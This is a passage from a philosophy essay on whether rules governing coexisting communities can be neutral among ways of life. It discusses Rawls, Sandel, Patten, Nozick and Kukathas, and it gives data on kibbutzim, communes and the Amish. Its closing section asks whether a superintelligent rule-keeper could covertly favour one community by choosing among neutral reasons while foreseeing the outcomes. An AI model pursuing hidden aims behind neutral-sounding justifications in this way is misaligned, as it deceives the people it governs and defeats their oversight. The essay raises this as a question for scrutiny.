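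## Whether neutrally aimed rules still rest on liberal values

Justice Douglas's dissent in *Yoder* rests on the belief that a child's own wishes should count when adults decide how she will live. Many people hold this belief, but the open city and the farm don't share it, because the farm's elders think a child's duties matter more than her wishes. Likewise, a rule-keeper whose framework rules are neutral in aim may still defend them with values that only some communities accept, such as individual consent. The farmers could then object to the reasons for a rule as well as its effects.

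### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel made this charge against Rawls in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. His target was the original position, Rawls's name for the imagined choice of principles behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls later summarised the objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People behind the veil can agree on principles only because they don't know their own conceptions of the good.
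2. Without that knowledge, they compare principles by the primary goods, such as rights and income, that each would give them.
3. Primary goods are more useful for some conceptions of the good than for others.
4. So the veil is not equally fair to everyone.

Nagel thought the resulting society would have a strong individualistic bias. Patten quotes Nagel's claim that the original position presupposes a liberal view of the good, in which the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", as long as he respects other people's rights.

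Suppose people behind the veil of ignorance must choose between two societies. In one, everybody earns 30 and keeps it. In the other, everybody pools their income and receives 25. If they count only income, they will choose the first. Someone whose ideal is a society without private income would have chosen the second, but behind the veil she doesn't know she holds this ideal.

Defenders of Rawls could reply that she loses nothing, because she can pool her 30 with people who agree with her. People can use money and rights together as well as alone. This reply satisfies the members of the commune, who only want to share with one another. It is especially strong in Nozick's framework, where like-minded people can run a whole town. But it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks private income corrupts everybody and wants nobody to have any.

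In his later work, Rawls answers Nagel by redefining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than what is most useful for whatever they want out of life. He also limits his theory to politics, so that citizens can organise the rest of their lives around God or a community. He acknowledges that this reply works only if one accepts that neutrality of influence is impracticable.

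The reply narrows the disagreement but does not end it. A monk and a banker may need very different things in private and still agree that each should have a vote and a fair trial. But the farm's elders may believe that God gave older people authority over the young in law as well as at home. They disagree with Rawls about what a citizen is, and therefore about what a citizen needs.

### When a loss counts as bias

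Rawls accepts Berlin's view that every social world excludes some worthwhile ways of life, so he needs a way to tell an unfortunate loss from an unfair one. He begins with two ways a doctrine can do badly under just institutions. It may directly conflict with the principles of justice, as the defence of slavery did in ancient Athens and the American South, or it may be permissible but fail to attract enough followers. As long as the farm lets people leave, its only risk is failing to attract enough followers.

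Rawls admits that "neutral" may be the wrong word for institutions under which permissible ways of life die out. He thinks the important question is whether the institutions are unjust to the people who hold those views. On his account, a political conception of justice is unjustly biased only if both of these conditions hold:

- Individualistic conceptions of the good are the only ones that can last, or they predominate so much that associations devoted to religion or community cannot flourish.
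- The conditions that led to this outcome are themselves unjust.

He finds history encouraging because many ways of life have survived and gained followers in democracies. He sees no reason to measure their success by numbers alone.

Suppose a framework starts with 50 religious or communal settlements, and eighty years later only four remain and individualistic ways of life predominate. For Rawls, this counts as bias only if the decline had an unjust cause, such as neighbouring cities seizing the settlements' land. He would not see bias if grown children had simply moved away, even if the last four settlements closed too. The settlements' remaining members therefore need more than the decline to show that the rules are biased. They must show that the rules are unjust, and Rawls will judge this by principles that they may not accept.

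Rawls anticipates the complaint that his theory leaves too little space for some ways of life. He answers that the only standard for sufficient space is a reasonable and defensible political conception of justice, and that a critic who wants more space must propose a better conception. This is a fair reply, since nobody can call an outcome unjust without some standard of justice. But it means his standard can't settle a dispute between liberals and people who reject liberal justice.

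Rawls also contrasts Berlin with the sociologist Max Weber. He reads Weber as describing a tragic clash between subjective commitments, whereas Berlin thinks the conflicting values are real. If Berlin is right, the end of the farm would destroy something of real worth, not just disappoint some people who liked it. A liberal can consistently regret that loss and still deny that anyone wronged the farmers.

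### Galston and Sandel

William Galston, himself a liberal, argues in *Liberal Purposes* (1991) that nobody can justify a form of political life without some view of what is good for people, and that liberals rely on such a view without admitting it. They assume that human life has worth, that it is good for people to achieve their purposes, and that reason should guide public decisions. Galston wants them to defend these assumptions openly. On his view, even the argument that nobody should have to live as a captive depends on a view of what is good for people, because it assumes that they are worse off when others stop them from pursuing their purposes. Most communities would accept that assumption, but a community that thought human purposes worthless beside obedience to God would reject it.

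Liberal institutions can discourage ways of life that are not suspect as a matter of justice, such as that of a silent religious order that closes because few young people want to live in silence. A liberal might reply that most of the lives these institutions discourage are suspect in this way, which may be true of slaveholders' lives but does not cover the religious order.

Michael Sandel, a leading critic of Rawls, objects to the way liberals set moral and religious beliefs aside in politics. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) recalls an earlier criticism of *A Theory of Justice*: Rawls pictured people as able to stand back from all their ends and choose among them, but religious duties and duties of solidarity can bind people who never chose them. Rawls later replied that citizens need to see themselves as independent of their ends only for political purposes,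 and that privately they may find it unthinkable to live without their faith.

Sandel thinks believers still lose something from this. Rawls regards citizens as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that a just claim carries political weight simply because somebody makes it. If a farmer asks the courts to close on the sabbath because God commands rest, and a city resident asks them to close because he likes a quiet day, Rawls gives both claims the same kind of standing, even though the farmer would say that the difference between a divine command and a preference is what matters most.

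Sandel's next argument concerns truth:

1. Political liberals set disputed moral and religious doctrines aside so that people can cooperate with mutual respect.
2. They don't claim that all these doctrines are false.
3. If one of them is true, the matter they have set aside may be more important than cooperation.
4. So whether it is reasonable to set a doctrine aside depends partly on whether it is true.

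Sandel's example is abortion. If the Catholic Church is right about the moral status of the fetus, he argues, a political liberal would have to explain why toleration and women's equality should outweigh some 1.5 million deaths a year. Sandel supports a right to abortion, but he thinks its defenders must show a moral difference between an early abortion and killing a child.

He also describes the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Senator Stephen Douglas, who wanted the national government to stay neutral on slavery and let each territory decide for itself. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to how the territories voted. Douglas's proposal was, in effect, a framework rule for self-governing communities. The exit right differs because it leaves the decision to individuals, so a slave may leave however the territory votes. But anyone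 who defends it on that ground has made a moral judgement that slaveholders reject.

Political liberals can say that modern Americans share a political culture that rejects slavery. Sandel answers that they could not have said so in 1858, when the Constitution counted slaves as three-fifths of a person for representation and required the return of those who escaped. Communities that have never shared a political culture similarly have none to appeal to. Still, his argument applies much better to disputes over whether one person may own another, which a rule-keeper can't avoid judging, than to disputes over whether farming is better than music, which it can easily leave alone.

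Sandel also doubts that people agree about justice any more than they agree about the good. People argue over taxation, free speech and capital punishment. A defender of Rawls could reply that they share principles and disagree only about how to apply them, as when supporters of free speech disagree about whether it protects racial insults. But Nozick and Rawls disagree about a question of principle, whether taxing the rich to help the poor violates anyone's rights. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas similarly notes in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001) that people have different ideas about what is right as well as about what is good. If so, a rule-keeper can't escape controversy by talking only about rights.

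### Neutrality as a downstream value

Patten openly bases neutrality on a value that isn't neutral. He contrasts an "upstream" view, on which neutrality is a master principle that limits every other justification, with his own "downstream" view, on which neutrality follows from other values in certain situations. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. It would be neutral between the two countries even though its reason isn't neutral.

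Patten's underlying value is a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the ability to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good that one actually holds. He explains the fairness part with the example of a town that funds its schools by taxing lacrosse, because lacrosse fans are keen enough to pay. The tax seems unfair because the fans must pay for something that everyone should pay for, even though the money goes to a just purpose and anyone can avoid the tax by taking up another sport. An income tax also leaves people with less money for their pursuits, but it doesn't single out one pursuit.

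Patten gives two general reasons to value self-determination. People usually benefit from good things only if those things have a place in their own conception of the good, and directing their lives by their own commitments may also be valuable in itself. Self-determination in this sense is less demanding than Mill's ideal of individuality. A farmer who has never considered another way of life can claim it, because Patten's account protects her conception of the good however she came to hold it.

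Not everyone will accept these reasons. Someone who believes that baptism saves an infant thinks a person can receive the greatest possible benefit without understanding or wanting it. And because the value Patten appeals to belongs to individuals, it protects the young woman who wants to leave the farm as much as it protects the elders who want to keep its customs.

Patten therefore concedes much of what Nagel alleged. He can tell people who value self-determination why they should want neutral rules, but he has no neutral argument for those who don't value it. He also lets other considerations outweigh neutrality, so he can accept a small subsidy that saves opera from disappearing, even though it would be slightly unfair to taxpayers who don't care for opera.

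The same value determines which conceptions of the good Patten leaves out. He excludes conceptions that are hostile to other people's self-determination, and those that reject other values of comparable or greater importance. He also allows the exclusion of "worthless" conceptions, which are so bad that people are better off failing to live by them, even if they find nothing better. He calls this a small concession to perfectionism, the view that the state should favour better ways of living. The concession is small only if whoever applies the definition is restrained. It could let a rule-keeper declare the farm's way of life worthless, which is the kind of judgement that neutrality of aim forbids, so framework rules would be safer without this exclusion.

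### Nozick's three kinds of utopian

Nozick's distinction between utopians helps show which communities could accept a value like Patten's. Existential utopians, who only want a community of their own, lose little by accepting that others may choose differently. Missionary utopians may accept self-determination for a religious reason, such as the belief that God wants only freely given faith. Imperialistic utopians reject it, since they would force other people into the way of life they think is right.

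The framework forbids imperialists to conquer their neighbours, which seems to make it partial to everyone else. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader replies that it excludes imperialistic behaviour but not imperialistic communities. Imperialists may still live by their own principles with anyone who agrees with them. Bader counts only people's preferences about their own community, because all of those preferences can in principle be satisfied together.

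Suppose Ann wants to live on the farm and Ben wants to live in the city. Carl wants to live on the farm and wants everybody else to live there too. All three can live where they want, but Carl can have his second wish only if Ben gives up the city. If Dora wanted everybody to live in the city, she and Carl could never both get what they want, however many resources the rule-keeper had.

Critics have accused Nozick of relying on unstated moral premises to deal with people like Carl. Bader thinks Nozick doesn't need any, because utopia means a world that is best for each of its inhabitants by their own standards. But that definition itself contains a moral premise. Carl could say that the best world is one in which people live rightly, whatever they think of it. To reject Carl's definition, one must hold that each person's own judgement matters, which is close to holding that self-determination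 matters. Bader grants that any framework, including Nozick's, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

The two kinds of preference are also harder to tell apart than the example suggests. A farmer who wants to belong to a community whose children stay has a preference about his own community, but he can have what he wants only if the children cooperate.

### Kukathas on the enforcer

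Communities that accept the same rights may still disagree about what those rights require, and a single rule-keeper can enforce its own interpretation. Kukathas makes this kind of objection to Nozick in *E pluribus plurum*. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that a state that protects the right to leave must decide how easy leaving should be, and must also collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus. He concludes that the state "will never be merely a framework", because it offers its own way of life and can defend it by force.

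If the rule-keeper charges every adult a tax of 3 a year for the common army, a city resident who earns 60 will barely notice. A farming family of two adults that produces only 4 more than it needs owes 6, so it has to grow more for sale or send somebody out to earn wages. The tax makes it harder for the family to live outside the market economy, although nobody designed it to do that.

Kukathas (2009), in *Two constructions of libertarianism*, presents a dilemma. In a "Union of Liberty", the authorities hold every community to strict standards of voluntariness, partly because children will be born into it. Such a society could end up under a strong authority with little respect for moral traditions that dissent from its own. In a "Federation of Liberty", the authorities don't impose those standards, so possibly none of the communities would respect liberty, and some might even practise slavery.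 Kukathas cautiously prefers the Federation. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's "Two Constructions of Libertarianism"*, objects that Kukathas has no theory of liberty and that his Federation is not libertarian.

Natural Rights Libertarian replies to Kukathas's case against Nozick by arguing that Kukathas describes real states, while Nozick defends an ideal one. Nozick claims that if people generally respected one another's rights, they would buy protection, one agency would become dominant, and a minimal state would emerge through these voluntary transactions. If that is right, the ideal state may be legitimate. But an ideal rule-keeper would still have to decide how much notice a departing farmer must give, and honest people who value her freedom could disagree about whether to require a day or a month.

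Abolishing the rule-keeper wouldn't remove this problem either. If the city thinks someone who leaves the farm may take a share of its property and the farm disagrees, they must bargain, fight or find an arbitrator. Kukathas is right that a single enforcer makes its interpretation binding on everyone, but without an enforcer the stronger community may impose its interpretation on the weaker one.

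### An exit right for people who never joined

People often defend the right to leave by comparing a community to a club, which members can resign from because they chose to join, but the farmers think that a girl born on the farm belongs to it as she belongs to her family, with duties that began before she could choose anything. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* contrasts an adult convert who chooses to give all her property to a religious commune with a child born there later, who made no such choice. A liberal concludes from the child's lack of choice that she must be free to leave, while the farmers conclude that belonging never depended on choice.

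The best argument to offer the farmers is that a person can have a duty without anyone being entitled to enforce it. A son may have a duty to visit his sick mother, and his neighbours may rightly think badly of him if he doesn't, but few people would want the police to make him go. The farmers can likewise go on believing that membership is unchosen and that their daughter has a duty to stay, and give up only the power to keep her there by force. Rawls treats churches in this way. The law doesn't require them to elect their bishops and doesn't stop them from condemning apostasy, but it doesn't recognise apostasy as a crime, and members are always free to leave.

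Another argument is that two communities can claim the same person. Suppose the farm counts anyone whose father is a farmer there as a member, and a neighbouring community counts anyone whose mother was born there. A girl whose father is from the farm and whose mother is from the neighbouring community belongs to both by birth. If each community may hold its members by force, their claims conflict, and the farmers have a reason to want some common rule. Letting the girl decide would settle the matter, but so would giving priority to her father's community or to the one where she was born. The argument therefore shows that communities need some limit on enforcing membership, but it doesn't show that the limit must be an individual's right to leave.

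Neither argument will persuade elders who believe that God commands them to hold members by force, or that their daughter will lose her soul if she leaves. The rule-keeper could tell them that forced faith is worthless to God, but that is a theological claim, and they may know of scriptures that contradict it. If it instead takes no position on her soul, Sandel's argument about truth applies, because no earthly freedom could be worth her soul if the elders are right. A rule-keeper that lets her leave anyway need not say that their religion is false, but it has decided that the danger they see does not justify force. It can defend that decision by appealing to her interest in living by her own convictions, but the elders do not share that value.

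## Which ways of life common rules between communities favour

Letting members leave changes a community, whatever the people enforcing the rule believe. Other framework rules also help some communities and weaken others, and most of these effects are the same whoever enforces the rules. These effects depend on how many children a community has, what it owns in common, how much it asks of its members and where it finds new ones. The best evidence comes from communes and religious groups in Israel and the United States. Nearly all of these groups let people leave, so they are better evidence of which communities do well under an exit right than of what would happen without one.

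### Exit and equal sharing

In a community that shares income equally, as the commune does, the right to leave is worth most to the highest earners. The Israeli kibbutzim, a well-studied example, traditionally owned all property in common and gave every member an equal share of income, regardless of ability or effort. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members.

The economist Ran Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats a kibbutz as a form of insurance. People who don't yet know how much they will be able to earn agree to pool their incomes. Later, some of them discover that they could earn far more outside. In his model, such a member stays only if

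equal share of income + value of the common property ≥ what she could earn outside.

Common property affects whether a member stays because she loses it if she leaves. In the earlier example, each of a commune's ten members receives 30, and one of them could earn 120 on her own. She will stay only if the houses, the dining hall and everything else the commune owns are worth at least 90 a year to her. The model therefore predicts that the most productive members will be the most likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim will lose fewer people and share more equally.

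To test the first prediction, Abramitzky used linked records from the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995, which covered a random 4 per cent of the population. All kibbutzim still shared equally then, and more than 20 per cent of their members left between the two censuses. Having at least a high-school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely. Members who left for the city earned more than similar people who had always lived there. Educated people are also more likely to leave other villages for cities, but education made a larger difference in the kibbutzim.

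Abramitzky used a financial crisis to test the second prediction. Kibbutzim used to guarantee one another's debts and had similar living standards. In 1985 a government programme against inflation left some with heavy debts, depending largely on when they had borrowed. The mutual guarantees later ended, so each kibbutz had to live on its own wealth. He calculates that an increase of one standard deviation in a kibbutz's wealth raised its probability of keeping full equal sharing from about 14 to 26 per cent. The same increase in his measure of socialist ideology raised it from about 12 to 19 per cent. Before the reforms, richer kibbutzim lost fewer members, while the share of members who voted for socialist parties made no measurable difference to how many left.

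Some financial officers made better decisions than others, so the crisis was not purely a matter of luck. Wealth explained only 14 per cent of the variation in equality between kibbutzim, and ideology 6 per cent. The founders chose an egalitarian life and most later members grew up in one, so a random group that pooled its incomes would probably lose its high earners faster than the kibbutzim did.

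The results suggest that the commune's future depends heavily on what the exit right lets people take with them. Suppose its common property is worth 90 a year to each member. The highest earner then has 120 a year if she stays, including her income of 30, and also 120 if she leaves with nothing. If the exit right lets her take her share of the property, she has 210 a year by leaving. This small change, which seems fair to the person leaving, could end equal sharing for the other nine members.

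### How strict communities can gain from exit

An exit right can also strengthen a community by letting its least committed members go. The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) explains why in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, which models religion as a club good that members produce together and enjoy more when the others take part fully. Half-hearted members can enjoy singing, friendship and help in hard times while contributing little. Unusual clothing and strict prohibitions put such people off, which may leave the remaining members better off even though the rules have no other use. Iannaccone applies the same reasoning to communes, fraternities, political parties and families.

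Suppose 60 members of a church give it ten hours a week and 40 give it one, an average of 6.4 hours. If the church adopts a dress code so strict that the 40 leave, the average rises to 10, and everyone who stays is among equally devoted people. But the total falls from 640 hours to 600, so a community with an expensive building to maintain might prefer to keep its less devoted members. The dress code can raise the average this way only if the 40 are free to leave. When the farm's elders could forbid departures, they also kept the people who skipped prayers and hid radios.

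If this reasoning is right, strict communities should last longer than lax ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. The theory is that demanding rituals and taboos signal commitment. Somebody who planned to avoid work would not bother to keep them, so members who see one another keeping them can cooperate with more trust. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular ones did not, so strict demands alone evidently don't hold a community together.

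The causation could also run the other way, because a leader can demand more from people who are already devoted. The evidence on churches is disputed on separate grounds. The sociologist Gerald Marwell called his 1996 comment on Iannaccone's work *We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*.

Evidence from later communes gives less support to the idea that religion or strictness helps a community survive. The sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, traced 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the religious ones, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. They cite a much larger gap from Stephan and Stephan's 1973 study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, in which 63 per cent of religious communes but only 17 per cent of secular ones lasted ten years.

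Even the smaller gap may have little to do with religion. When Bader and colleagues controlled for each commune's size, age, land ownership and other features, using the 233 communes with complete records, religion no longer had a significant effect. Neither did a joining fee, shared income or a rural location, which they regard as rough signs of strictness. Sosis and Bressler had a much more detailed measure of what communes demanded, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Five years is also a short time to see whether strictness helps.

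Both studies are limited by which communes existed. Bader and colleagues drew theirs from a directory that accepts any nonviolent group that lets its members leave, so every commune in their sample followed two of the framework rules, at least officially. An estimated 700 others refused to be listed, some because they wanted no publicity or no new members. Those communities probably have the most in common with the farm.

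### Growth over generations

Over several generations, the number of children in a community can matter more than how many people leave it. If nobody joins from outside and all children survive, a community's size changes in each generation by a factor of

(children per woman ÷ 2) × the share of children who stay.

The formula divides by two because the children replace their fathers as well as their mothers. The table applies it to invented figures for the farm and the city, each starting with 1,000 people.

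| Community | Children per woman | Share who stay | Factor per generation | Size after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, if most children stay | 6 | 85% | 2.55 | about 42,300 |
| Farm, if half stay | 6 | 50% | 1.5 | about 5,060 |
| Farm, if few stay | 6 | 30% | 0.9 | about 660 |
| City | 1.6 | 95% | 0.76 | about 330 |

The exit right is the same in every row. The farm grows about 42-fold if 85 per cent of its children stay and about 5-fold if half do, but it shrinks if fewer than a third stay. The same exit rule can therefore favour a strict community or erode it. Almost all the city's children stay, but the city would shrink even if they all did, so it survives only if people join it.

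Some of those people will come from the farm. In the first generation, the 1,000 farmers have 3,000 children. If 85 per cent stay and the other 450 all move to the city, the city grows to 1,210 people instead of shrinking to 760. Both communities then gain members, so one's growth need not come at the other's expense. The open city may survive because of large farm families, whose way of life its residents would never choose.

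The Amish, a group of Christian churches in North America whose members travel by horse and buggy, have grown rapidly in this way. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 per cent from about 318,390 in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. A few outsiders have joined, but almost all the growth comes from members' children.

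With five children and 85 per cent staying, the formula gives a factor of about 2.1 per generation, which roughly fits the college's estimate that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Since 2017 the population has grown at a rate that would double it in about 22 years, and growth in the latest year was slower, at about 2.5 per cent.

Other strict communities that permit exit may not keep 85 per cent of their children, as the Amish do. Today's Amish descend from people who stayed when they had the chance to leave, and the relatives who most wanted another life left generations ago. Amish children are legally free to leave, but since the *Yoder* case they have been allowed to stop school after the eighth grade, which makes it harder to start a career elsewhere. Nobody knows how many would stay if they all went to high school or heard Alexander's compulsory lesson about other communities.

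### Knowledge of other ways of life

A guarantee that everyone learns about the outside world makes the exit right more useful, since few people move to a place they have never heard of. The guarantee most benefits communities that look attractive from a distance. A teacher can easily describe a city's theatres and wages to a child of fourteen, but will find it harder to convey the pleasures of living among people who have known you since birth. A silent religious order may be at an even greater disadvantage.

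The guarantee also hurts communities whose members stay only because they know of nothing better, but it need not ruin every close-knit community. Kibbutz members regularly met other Israelis, at the latest during military service at eighteen, and the kibbutzim still grew until the mid-1980s. Their standard of living was also above the national average. Departures rose sharply in the late 1980s, when many kibbutzim had become poorer, although members had long known about life outside.

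A lesson with a small effect could matter a lot over time. Suppose it reduces the share of children who stay in each community from 85 to 75 per cent. The farm, with six children per woman, still grows, but its growth factor per generation falls from 2.55 to 2.25, and after four generations it is about 26 times its original size instead of 42. If women in the commune have 2.4 children each, its growth factor falls from 1.02 to 0.9, which turns slow growth into decline. The same lesson harms the community with fewer children more, even if that community does not object to it.

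These figures count only the people who leave. The political theorist John Tomasi thinks that liberal institutions also change the people who stay. In *Liberalism Beyond Justice* (2001), he describes how public values "spill over" into private life. Brown University, in its account of the book, asks how far a liberal society can be a home to the people whose viewpoints it was designed to include. His argument runs roughly as follows:

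1. Liberal institutions lead people to treat one another as free and equal citizens, with rights they can claim.
2. People tend to carry this way of thinking into their families, friendships and churches.
3. It fits some private ways of life much better than others.
4. So liberal institutions reshape private life unevenly, even if they are neutral in aim.

Suppose a girl on the farm learns that she may leave whenever she likes, and decides to stay. Her grandmother never thought of staying as a decision, but the girl may come to see it as one she can reconsider after every quarrel with her husband or the elders. The farm has as many members as before, and its prayers and work are no harder, but its members no longer think of belonging in the same way. A city resident who takes the same lesson learns nothing that conflicts with how she already lives.

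The second step is the least certain. People often keep different standards for different parts of life. Many Catholics vote for their politicians without expecting to vote for their bishops, and a judge may defend equal rights at work and have a very traditional marriage. How far liberal standards carry over into the rest of life probably depends on how often people use liberal institutions. A farmer who sees a rule-keeper's official twice in her life is much less exposed to those standards than someone who spends twelve years in a common school.

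Tomasi thinks liberals can keep their institutions but should take more responsibility for how these affect private life, partly through an education that helps young people work out how their rights as citizens fit with their own beliefs. A teacher sent by the rule-keeper could follow this advice by explaining why people stay in their communities as well as how they can leave.

Another political theorist, Stephen Macedo, had taken a more favourable view of this transformation in *Diversity and Distrust* (2000). He argues that a liberal democracy can't assume its citizens will support it. It needs people who tolerate their rivals and accept laws they voted against, and not every family or church produces such people unaided. He therefore thinks liberal institutions should shape people's wider beliefs and habits, mostly by gentle means. One of his examples is the Catholic Church, which had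 long opposed religious freedom but accepted it at the Second Vatican Council in 1965. He gives some of the credit to American Catholics' experience of living under religious freedom for generations. Macedo therefore sees uneven spillover as often a sign that liberal institutions are working.

This is a good answer for people who govern one another by voting, because a citizen who despises her neighbours' rights can vote to take those rights away. It is less convincing for communities that govern themselves. The city needs the farmers to keep the peace and let people leave, but has little need for them to become liberal in their marriages or worship. A rule-keeper that introduces a lesson hoping to make the farmers more liberal is also not neutral in aim, however good the results. Macedo could accept this, since he thinks liberals should want to shape people and should say so.

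### The ban on force

The ban on force mainly helps communities that can't or won't defend themselves. Suppose each community would need one member in ten to stand guard without it. The city can post 100 of its 1,000 residents. If the farmers' religion forbids fighting, they must hire guards or hope nobody attacks them. Once a common army enforces the ban, the farmers can live by their faith much more safely, and the city gets most of its guards back. Pacifists thus depend on other people's willingness to fight, and they may have to help pay for an army they think it wrong to join.

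A ban on attacking other communities most disadvantages those that live by raiding and those that see conquest as the highest form of courage. Few people will regret this, but it is still an effect on a way of life. The ban also favours whoever held the land when it began. If a city seized a valley from its neighbours the year before, they can no longer take it back by force, so the city's gain is protected unless whoever enforces the ban also hears older claims.

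Which communities the rules favour depends heavily on what the rule-keeper counts as force. Many Amish churches shun members who leave after baptism, so relatives and friends limit their dealings with them. Shunning involves no physical force, but a person who leaves may find it harder to lose her family's company than to pay a large fine. If the rule-keeper treats shunning as a kind of force, strict communities lose one of their strongest means of keeping members. If it permits shunning, those communities can keep leaving difficult while obeying both the ban on force and the exit right. A prosperous commune also discourages leaving, though more mildly, because members give up valuable common property when they go.

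There is little direct evidence on how the ban affects different communities, since researchers would need to compare groups that live under such a ban with similar groups that don't. The directory that Bader and colleagues used admits only nonviolent groups, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

### Freedom to recruit

A community with few children can still grow if it is free to seek converts. Its growth factor per generation is the factor for births plus the number of lasting converts per member. Suppose a missionary community has two children per woman and 80 per cent of the children stay, which gives a factor of 0.8 for births. If every ten members also win four lasting converts over their lives, the total factor is 1.2, and the community doubles in four generations. If most other communities shut its missionaries out and every ten members win only one lasting convert, the total factor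 is 0.9, and the community loses about a third of its members in the same time.

Celibate communities depend on recruiting even more. The Shakers were an American religious society known for celibacy and joint ownership of property (Coşgel 2022, *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes*). Because they had no children, 1,000 Shakers needed 1,000 lasting recruits in every generation to keep their numbers steady. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A rule against recruiting would have ended them within a lifetime, even if it applied equally to everyone.

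The freedom to recruit is worth very little to a community that grows through births, as the Amish do. It mainly exposes the farm to missionaries from other communities. A count of converts may overstate the farm's losses, because missionaries tend to win over people who are already unhappy, some of whom would have left for the city anyway. If the converts were also the least committed members, Iannaccone's reasoning suggests that those who remain may even be better off.

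The effects of freedom to recruit depend heavily on whether communities may turn people away. A community that shares its income equally is most attractive to people who expect to earn less than the average. Kibbutzim therefore limited entry and screened applicants. Even so, Abramitzky found that people who moved from the city to a kibbutz had earned lower wages beforehand, owned less and worked fewer hours than those who stayed. If the rule-keeper required every community to admit anyone who wanted to join, the open city would be little affected, but the commune might have to give up equal sharing.

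### Dividing land and money

No rule about resources favours the same communities at every stage of their growth. Suppose the rule-keeper has 10,000 acres of unclaimed land to divide between the farm and the city. When each has 1,000 members, equal shares per head and equal shares per community would both give each community 5,000 acres. If the land is divided a generation later, when the farm has 2,550 members and the city 1,210, equal shares per head would give the farm about 6,780 acres, while equal shares per community would still give it 5,000.

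If the rule-keeper divides the land per head, everybody gets about 2.7 acres, so the farm receives about 6,780 acres and the city about 3,220. This treats individuals equally, but it rewards communities for having large families. City residents could object that they get less land because of other people's decisions to have six children. The farmers could answer that a child needs land however many siblings she has.

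If the rule-keeper divides the land equally among communities, each still gets 5,000 acres, which is about 2 acres per farmer and 4.1 per city resident. Smaller communities get more land per person under this rule, so it also gives people a reason to split up. If the farmers form three separate settlements, each of the four communities gets 2,500 acres, and the farmers have 7,500 in total. Splitting is much easier for some ways of life than for others. A city can't divide into three without losing much of what people came for. According to Elizabethtown College, the Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and more than half of all their settlements consist of a single congregation.

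The rule-keeper could also let communities keep whatever they claim first. This favours old communities, and new ones that can move quickly, over communities that form or grow later. The missionaries, who have only a few settlements, would have to buy or rent land from others. So would the farm if its population grew 42-fold, because at the original 7 acres per person it would need about 296,000 acres instead of 7,000. The Amish start new settlements partly to get fertile farmland at a reasonable price. If earlier owners hold all the good land and refuse to sell, the farm's large families will leave it crowded and poor, and fewer of the children may want to stay.

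Owning land appears to help communities survive. In the study by Bader and colleagues, communes that owned all their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving from 1995 to 2000, with other features held equal. The researchers point out that landownership may partly reflect a commune's existing financial health, so giving land to a struggling commune might help it less than this figure suggests. Only 37 per cent of religious communes owned their land, compared with 58 per cent of the others. A rule that left land with its existing owners would therefore have favoured the secular communes in this group, although it did not mention religion.

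It also matters whether the rule-keeper gives resources to communities or to their members. Suppose it has 1,000 to give for each person in the commune. If it pays the commune, which spends the money on housing that nobody can take away, the high earners have a reason to stay. If it pays the same sum into a personal account for each member, they can take the money with them when they leave, and equal sharing becomes harder to maintain. But a young woman leaving the farm would much rather have the account, because without it she may start her new life with nothing.

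## Neutral aims in a superintelligent rule-keeper

A human rule-keeper that pays for the commune's housing instead of paying into its members' personal accounts can only guess how many members will stay as a result. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, might know. People might also find it very hard to tell what such a system was aiming at. Human legislators mostly avoid these problems because they rarely foresee the effects of their laws in detail and other people can question them about their reasons.

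### Choosing a rule when the results are known

Suppose the rule-keeper must decide how soon a person may leave a community after saying she wants to. The farm now has 700 members, the city 1,300 and the commune 300. The table gives three candidate rules, a neutral reason for each, and invented forecasts of each community's membership in fifty years.

| Rule | Neutral reason for it | Farm | City | Commune |
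|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | Nobody stays anywhere unwillingly, even briefly | 500 | 1,600 | 200 |
| Leave after a month | Leavers and communities can settle their debts | 600 | 1,300 | 400 |
| Leave on one fixed day a year | Every community can plan its work | 850 | 1,150 | 300 |

None of these reasons ranks one way of life above another. But when the rule-keeper picks a rule, it knows that it is also choosing whether the farm will have 500, 600 or 850 people. Human legislators would argue about captivity, debts and planning, and only their grandchildren would learn how the rule had affected the farm's size.

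One reply is that foreseeing an effect is different from intending it. A doctor may know that a drug will make her patient drowsy, but she doesn't want that, and her treatment hasn't failed if he stays alert. Likewise, a rule-keeper that requires a month's notice so that people can settle their debts may foresee that the farm will lose 100 members, but its plan still succeeds if they stay. Neutrality of aim concerns a rule's purpose and the reasons for it, so foreseeing the loss doesn't by itself violate it. That seems right, since otherwise legislators could be neutral only if they didn't know what effects their rules would have.

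The reply doesn't explain why the rule-keeper chose a month's notice over the other two rules. Suppose it scores each rule out of 10 for protecting leavers and for preventing disputes. Leaving at once scores 9 and 3, a month's notice 6 and 6, and the fixed day 2 and 10, so every total is 12. If the rule-keeper gives slightly more weight to protecting leavers, leaving at once wins and the city grows, while slightly more weight on preventing disputes makes the fixed day win and the farm grow. Reasonable people could choose either weighting. A rule-keeper that knows which community each weighting helps can therefore favour the city without giving a partisan reason. To find out whether it has, we would need to know whether it would have chosen the same weights if the forecasts for the farm and the city had been swapped.

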